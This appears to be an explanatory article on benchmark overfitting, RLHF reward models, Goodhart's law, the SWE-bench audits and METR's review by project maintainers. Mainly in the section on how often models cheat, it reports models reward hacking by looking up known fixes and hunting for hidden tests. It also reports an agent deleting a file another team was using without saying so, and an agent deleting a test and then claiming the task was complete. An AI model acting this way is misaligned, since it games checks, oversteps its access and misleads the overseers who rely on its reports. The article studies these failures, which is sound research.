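# Benchmark overfitting when the target is human satisfaction rather than correctness

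## What it means to overfit a benchmark, with and without an answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use it to compare AI models. For a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the tasks might be school mathematics problems, chemistry questions or faults in software. Often the scoring rule is a kind of answer key. A computer compares the model's answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code and checks the output. Under other scoring rules, people read two answers and say which they like better. Buyers use these scores to choose models. Developers also use both kinds of score to train models through reinforcement learning, in which they let a model try outputs and adjust it towards those that score higher.

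Benchmark overfitting is a gain in score without a corresponding gain in the quality the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with two students who both score 92% on the same exam, one after learning the subject and the other after seeing the questions the night before. An examiner cannot tell them apart by their scores, and if the student is an AI model, the examiner usually cannot check what it was trained on either.

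Many people believe that overfitting is mainly a problem for benchmarks with answer keys, because a fixed rule has loopholes, while a person's liking has no rule to exploit. Judging that belief requires some understanding of how scores and quality diverge.

### Three routes to an inflated score

The crudest way to overfit a benchmark is to train on its answers. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data, can happen by accident, because researchers post benchmarks on the web and developers collect training text from it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of contamination from a test of four base models, which have had only their initial training on raw text. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, then kept writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems of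 the same test in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 9% for a comparable DeepSeek model. When every leaked example was marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. That correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided.

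A small experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much leaked answers can raise scores. A model trained further on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks. A slightly smaller training set that included three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.27%, and 1.2 million clean examples raised it to 61.18%. The leak therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using eighty times as much clean data. Real cases are usually less clear. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) finds contamination in the openly documented model Olmo 3 and concludes that benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory.

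A developer who never trains on a test item can still overfit by choosing among many versions of a model according to their test scores. Training runs produce a series of saved versions, and Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions that benchmarks guide the choice between them. Each score depends partly on luck, because a model that would solve 78% of all tasks of some type will typically miss that figure by a point or two on a set of 500, depending on which tasks the set contains. Picking the top scorer from a long list therefore selects for luck as well as ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

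Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They drew thousands of random samples of the tasks, ranked all 173 models on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. The two leading models scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the test secret would not remove this luck, because it does not come from a leak.

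The same thing happens with prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that once test items guide the search for the best prompt, the winning score no longer predicts performance on new tasks. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a whole field can overfit a benchmark in good faith. Researchers keep the techniques that help on a popular benchmark, so over time the field's techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular.

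The evidence is mixed on how common deliberate tuning is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that developers seemed likely to optimise for with their capabilities on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant difference. But an average can hide a few bad cases, and some newer results look worse. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks, but 68.0% of the same tasks after small changes to their requirements or starting code. Some of that drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

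The remaining route to overfitting is for a model to learn habits that the scoring rule rewards but nobody wanted, which requires neither a leak nor luck. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so they don't penalize guessing. The paper reports that a DeepSeek model, asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The paper also compares a hypothetical Model A, which signals its uncertainty and never makes things up, with a Model B that is similar except that it always guesses. Model B scores higher, though anyone relying on the answers would want Model A. This argument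 about incentives doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real models comes from the grading.

Fresh questions expose a model that memorised the old ones and remove the advantage of lucky picks. They don't correct for guessing, because Model B would beat Model A on any number of new questions under the same rule. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training language models from human feedback, distinguishes overfitting in the narrow sense, where results worsen on held-out examples, from over-optimisation, where the score rises on held-out examples too but the real goal is not better met. Benchmark overfitting as defined above includes both.

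Scores based on what people like also reward habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons, people chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A model could learn to use more of both, but these numbers do not prove that anyone was fooled, since a list may simply be easier to read.

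### One request, graded twice

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that removes duplicate customers from a mailing list.

A developer could grade the result with unit tests, small programs that run the code on a known input and compare the output with the expected one. Three tests might check that a list with one repeated name comes back one entry shorter, a list without repeats comes back unchanged, and an empty list stays empty. The score is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise. A training score computed by a program in this way is called a verifiable reward. It takes very little compute, comes out the same every time, and isn't affected by a charming explanation. But a function that treats "Ann Lee" and "ann lee" as two customers passes all three tests. So does a function that returns stored outputs for the three test inputs and doesn't remove duplicates from any other list. Reward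 hacking means raising the training score in a way its designers did not intend.

The person who asked for the function could grade it instead. They see two versions, each with a short explanation, and click on the one they prefer. That click is a preference signal, which is any evidence of what people like that somebody uses as a score, such as votes, ratings, thumbs-up, or what users do next. The person may notice things the tests never covered, such as the function keeping the older address when they wanted the newer one. If they read code, they will spot the stored outputs. But they may also pick the version with the friendlier explanation and not discover its mistake until Ann Lee receives two letters.

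A score can be used to rank finished models or to train new ones. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers treat these uses as separate subjects, even though both involve much the same task of assigning a number to how good an output is. A weakness in the score matters in both uses, but more in training, because reinforcement learning repeatedly optimizes the model against that score.

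### How comparisons become a training score

People can't grade every output in a training run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a way around this, tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Chatbot developers later adopted the method.

1. The model produces a pair of outputs. In the 2017 experiments these were video clips one or two seconds long; for a chatbot they are two answers to the same question.
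2. A person chooses the better one, or calls a tie. The contractors in the experiments took three to five seconds over a typical pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second model trained on these choices to predict which output people would prefer. It gives every output a single number.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model towards outputs with high numbers. Some of the new outputs go back to people for comparison, and the cycle repeats.

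Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, which saved a lot of labour.

Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If output A has score sA and output B has score sB, then

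P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

If one version of the mailing-list function scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the difference is 1. Since exp(-1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that 73 people in 100 will prefer the first version. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73, because only the difference counts. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

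In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the person picked the version with the predicted 73%, the penalty is 0.31; if they picked the other one, it is 1.31, and the adjustment is larger. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". One reason is that people make mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a given choice was random.

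A comparison records which answer won but not why. Under the formula, a 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to a score difference of about 0.64. If the answers differed in no other way, the reward model would learn to add 0.64 points for list formatting, whatever the list contains. Reward models may favor habits like this more than their raters did. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one of the five habits, and collected human verdicts on 100 pairs for each habit. On average, the correlation between having more of the habit and winning was slightly negative for human judgments (-0.12) and more clearly positive for a reward model's (+0.36).

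### Goodhart's law and the three gaps

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, which Lambert credits to a 1996 essay by K. Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing one cares about. Ratings are a decent proxy for the quality of ordinary answers, because the answers people rate highly are mostly the better ones. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including unusual outputs for which the connection between rating and quality never held. The law doesn't specify how soon this happens or how bad it gets. Both depend on how much the score differs from the thing one cares about, and such differences can arise in three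 separate places.

Whenever a program does the grading, there is a gap between what it checks and what the task requires. For example, the three tests pass even though Ann Lee is still on the list twice. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites research on weak test suites and on benchmark tasks whose descriptions differ from what developers ask for in practice. A check can also be too strict. One task in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale without giving vocal ranges, but its hidden tests enforce four of them.

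With human grading, there is a gap between a person's rating and their satisfaction. They click a rating at one moment, but their satisfaction depends on how they regard the answer once they have used it and seen what it does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators approved a grasp that had not happened, and they would have changed their minds if they had seen it from a second camera.

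The gap between satisfaction and benefit is harder to see because the person may never have reason to complain. Someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, hears that it is brilliant, and happily puts their savings into the business. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites evidence that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal lives. But in its own analysis of three collections of human comparisons, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

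### The case for human judgement, and the case against

The belief that human judgement is the safer target comes partly from AI safety research. OpenAI presented learning from human comparisons as a step towards safe AI because it spares people from writing goals down, and a simple proxy for a complex goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. Its example was a backflip, which most people would struggle to define but can easily recognise when it is done well. A simulated robot learned one from about 900 human judgements, collected in under an hour. Writing a formula for the same movement took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

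The strongest version of the argument goes further than OpenAI did. On this view, a shortcut is an output that satisfies a written rule but misses its purpose, so there can be no shortcut without a written rule. Unit tests are written rules. They are finite and stay the same throughout training, which gives reinforcement learning time to find what they leave out. A person who says which of two answers they prefer isn't following a written rule. They can weigh considerations that nobody listed in advance, and they can start marking down a new trick when it begins to annoy them. The argument also relies on the goal itself: if the aim is to please people, an answer that pleases them hasn't evaded anything.

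An observation by Christiano and colleagues supports the claim that human judges mark tricks down. When they gathered all the human comparisons at the start of training, their Pong-playing system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the model learns. A fixed record of old preferences was easier to exploit than continuing judgement.

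The opposing argument also starts from the absence of a formula, without which no one can tell a shortcut from an improvement. When the mailing-list function returns stored outputs, an engineer can explain what is wrong and write a fourth test, because the task exists apart from the tests. When a chatbot's approval rating rises five points, its answers may have become more helpful or more flattering, and the clicks look the same either way. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a related point about contaminated answer keys. An inflated score is indistinguishable from a real gain from inside a training run, so detecting it takes an outside measurement, such as withheld variants of the test. People know how to build one for arithmetic or code, but for pleasantness the obvious outside measurement is to ask more people whether they are pleased, which repeats the measurement in doubt. OpenAI could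 identify the robot's trick because whether a hand holds an object is a physical fact, and it dealt with the problem by adding lines to the picture that helped evaluators judge depth. It is not clear what would give evaluators similar help in judging pleasantness.

Opponents can add that training still uses a formula. People don't judge by one, but reinforcement learning optimizes against a reward model instead of people's direct judgments, and the reward model is a formula that stays fixed until somebody refits it. Defenders will answer that developers can refit it with new comparisons as often as they like. Refitting corrects the errors raters notice, but the two sides disagree about how many errors raters miss.

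## SWE-bench: coding tests that leaked and misgraded

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs graded by unit tests, came out in 2023. OpenAI and the original researchers released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped endorsing Verified and recommended a successor called SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, it withdrew that recommendation too.

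### How a bug report becomes a test

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and edit it together. A user of an open-source project posts an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed edit to the code, usually with new unit tests to show that the edit works. If the project's maintainers approve the edit, they merge it. SWE-bench uses issues resolved in this way from 12 projects written in the programming language Python.

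In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, the benchmark runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second group passed both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the model broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

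One good task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test runs kernS on that text and checks that it returns the right expression, so any working fix will pass.

Other tasks are much less fair, because programmers wrote the tests only to check their own edits. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function ignored an option named "copy". The maintainers decided to phase out the option, and the test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the pull request. A model that made the option work instead would fail.

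OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks by having 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers labelled each task, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and released 500 of the rest. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 33.2% of those 500, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

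The Verified version therefore corrected scores that were too low. It did not address leaks, and OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

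In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task involves changing Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that a diagram feature recognises type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes the tests. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description didn't request. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

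Flaws like these matter more as models improve. When GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 tasks, the 82 bad ones could explain at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and most of those could be bad ones. If all 82 reject correct fixes, a model can legitimately solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%, so the leading model had less than three points left to gain. That ceiling is approximate because a model may guess the function name the tests require. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because OpenAI had selected tasks that its model tended to fail.

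A model can get past the ceiling if it has memorized the original fix, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter named edit_only, although the description doesn't ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Leaked knowledge helps most on tasks like this, because a programmer who has only the description can't know the name. The bad tests therefore give contaminated models an advantage, in addition to failing valid solutions written from the description.

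To see how far the leak went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, original fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers contained and whether GPT-5's questions had given too much away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django task from a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from only the task's identification number. These hand-picked examples of strong contamination show that models from all three companies had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

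Brand and Denain (2025) had already made a much more favourable estimate of the benchmark's quality. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, they put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85, they estimated that about 6% of the benchmark was flawed, or 10% if the rate also held for tasks that only one or two systems had solved.

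Epoch AI's estimate of 25 to 50 bad tasks is closer to OpenAI's result than it looks, because the 82 bad tasks OpenAI found are 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks but only 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Lenient judging probably doesn't explain Epoch AI's lower count, since Brand and Denain wrote that they had judged strictly to get an upper bound. OpenAI did look at more tasks, with more reviewers on each. If Epoch AI's figure is right, the highest score that sound work can reach is 90% to 95%, and the models of early 2026 still had room to improve. Brand and Denain agreed with OpenAI about leaks, rating the contamination risk as high and noting that half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier and nearly half came from Django.

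### SWE-Bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, also drawn from the history of existing projects. When OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, the same questioning method had found fewer and milder leaks, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it put an asterisk on the model's Pro score and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

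OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a July 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each suspect task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

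The lower count is enough to show that the top score was inflated. If 200 tasks are broken, the 531 sound ones make up 72.6% of the set. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so even if the model solved every sound task, 56 passes, or 7.7 percentage points, came from broken ones. On the engineers' count, at least 105 passes, or 14.4 points, came from broken tasks.

That doesn't prove that any model cheated. Some tasks are broken because their tests check too little, so a model can pass with an incomplete fix submitted in good faith. The AI-assisted review put 4.1% of all tasks, about 30, in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Even if the model passed all 30, that leaves 26 of its 56 passes on tasks with some other fault, such as a test that demands an unstated detail. The model may have passed those by remembering the original fix, but it may also have followed the project's naming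 habits and arrived at the expected name.

By the same arithmetic, scores also rose steeply on the sound tasks, so the broken tasks can explain only part of the improvement. A model with 587 passes must have solved at least 387 of the 531 sound tasks, or 73%, even if it passed every broken one. The model that scored 23.3% can have solved at most 32% of the sound tasks.

The models may not have worked those answers out themselves, because the fixes are on the public web. Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Usually it had found the merged pull request online. In other cases it had searched the project's edit history, which was still in the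 test environment, for the later edit that repaired the fault.

Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8 Max had looked up roughly 400 fixes in the first run but lost only about 100 passes in the second, so it could apparently have passed most of those tasks anyway, by skill or from memory. The gaps also depend on the instructions, since Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

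People found all of these faults because the tests are code that anyone can run and read. An engineer can point to the line that requires get_annotation, other engineers can check the complaint, and someone can count how many tasks share the defect. AI has made this less work, as the Pro audit shows. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned past incidents into a list of eight recurring flaws, a checklist for benchmark designers and an auditing system called BenchJack. But a benchmark that people can audit may still go unaudited for a long time. Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI retired it. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI published its totals for both benchmarks without saying which tasks it found broken, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores on the sound ones.

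### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test places a model in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which it cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while two recent Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

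These are rates for ordinary office and computing jobs, not for coding benchmarks in particular. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a model has to free up space in shared file storage. One model deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen programming problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly all the models looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's edit history, then the database that stores it, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated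 in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

Cheating on this scale can make a measurement useless. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the longest task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long a person would take. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR considered neither figure reliable.

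The problem seems rarer outside benchmarks. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) analysed 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent was supposed to convert a set of tests. It deleted one it could not convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

Reported cheating rates run from 1% to 94%, too wide a range to describe a single tendency. They depend on how hard the task is, whether a shortcut is available, what the instructions imply about acceptable work and what the researchers count as cheating. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, have little in common, so their results don't show that OpenAI has solved the problem. Still, Gray Swan's low figures for some of the strongest models are evidence against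 the idea that cheating simply grows with ability. So is Jain's finding that the gap between open and sealed conditions was generally smaller for OpenAI's models than for recent Claude models. Gui argues that models learn the habit in training. Developers use tasks much like those in SWE-bench to train models with verifiable rewards, and if the training environment contains the answer, reinforcement learning will reward a model for finding it.

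### What has replaced them

Some newer benchmarks keep the automatic tests and try to prevent leaks. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, a model receives a finished program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the model has no internet access, and the environment contains neither the source code nor its history. It is harder to rule out that the model remembers the code from training, because the 200 programs are open source and some, such as the database SQLite, are well known.

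Private code offers better protection. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents tasks from business software that the company licensed from its owners. The best model solved 38.8% of them, but there are only ten tasks, so a single misgraded one can move the score by as much as ten points. Other companies keep the whole benchmark private, as Cursor does with CursorBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), and Ganhotra objects that nobody outside the company can check such a number. Secrecy prevents leaks, but also independent audits that might reveal bad tests.

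Another approach is to use more human judgement in grading. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing criteria for code they would merge into their own projects. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the other criteria contribute to a weighted total. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one in the public project, which should make a remembered or looked-up fix less useful. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards.

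FrontierCode deliberately includes requirements that its instructions don't state. If a user reports a bug and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the criteria require fixing both, as a thorough programmer would. In the SWE-bench audits, unstated requirements were one of the main faults. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have inferred the requirement, which only people who know the work can decide. METR went further and asked maintainers to review code that had already passed SWE-bench's tests.

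Judgement doesn't settle which model is best, either. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* compares two other replacements, DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench. On DeepSWE, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 does about as well as Anthropic's newer Fable 5, while on Senior SWE-Bench, Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 beats OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6. Perhaps one of DeepSWE's 113 tasks resembled the essay author's own work, so the author concluded that the overall score was meaningless for them personally. Senior SWE-Bench also awards a "tasteful solve" to solutions that score well enough on a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) and are less than twice as long as a reference solution, so a correct and readable repair can be disqualified for its length alone.

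## METR's review: project maintainers judge code that passed the tests

Maintainers look for more than passing tests when they decide whether to merge a change. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct. ("PR" means pull request, and "main" is the official copy of a project's code.)

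### How the review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a tool for running tests). Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from earlier Epoch AI runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

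The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. METR counted every other failing patch as one the maintainers would reject, and it used these 31 to check that assumption. The 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. This supports the assumption, but only weakly, because METR didn't choose the 31 at random, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject working solutions.

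METR mixed in 47 human patches, the original fixes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state before each fix. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close the patch was to being ready to merge.

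Conditions differed from ordinary review in two ways. The projects' automatic checks would not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object to patches without new tests, which helped the models because they had not been asked to write any.

### The adjustment for noise

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged them all. A model whose code was as good as the human patches should therefore score about 68%. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. The test scores needed no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

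After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers accepted about 39% of those from the models and 68% of those from people.

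The 68% comes from a sample of 47, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. There would still be an adjusted gap across that range, from about 16 points if the true figure were 55% to about 30 points if it were 81%.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It examines 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to fix performance problems, and 9 of them either brought no significant gain or made performance worse. If METR's maintainers also accepted some bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high.

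METR also expressed the gap in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. These figures are rougher than the acceptance rates because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

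### Which faults a better test could catch

METR sorted the rejections into three main groups. Some patches did not solve the reported problem, or solved it with bugs. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were poor code, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The reasons for failure varied by model. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's code barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone, whereas the older model more often failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

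The first two groups concern what the code does, so in principle more thorough tests would catch them. It is less clear whether tests would catch poor quality. *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller METR study, lists quality faults in more detail. METR's own staff reviewed 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for longer tasks, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faults in their documentation, and three broke rules on formatting or similar matters. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix such a patch, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that maintainers had spent on the original tasks.

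Most large projects already use programs to check formatting. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe ways to automate checks for several other complaints. Their work became the first version of Cognition's benchmark. The table compares such checks with what they leave for a person to decide. An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs.

| Fault in the patch | Automatic check | What a person still has to decide |
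|---|---|---|
| Does not solve the problem | More unit tests | What the user wanted, if the request was vague |
| Breaks other code | Wider tests of the whole project | Which untested behaviour matters |
| Breaks formatting rules | The project's own formatting tools | Almost nothing |
| Comes with useless tests | Run them on the old code, where they should fail | Whether they cover the right cases |
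| Changes too much | Limits on the files and lines changed | Where to set the limits |
| Hard to read, or unlike the code around it | An LLM judge with written criteria | Most of the question |

Once a project has written down its local customs, a program can often check whether code follows them. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark of whether coding agents comply with a project's policies.

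Automating a rule is harder when reviewers disagree about it. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a patch to Qt, a toolkit for building applications. One reviewer approved it, and another blocked it because they thought it should cover more. They argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the programmer abandoned the patch, and never submitted another to that project. An automatic limit on scope would only have enforced one reviewer's opinion.

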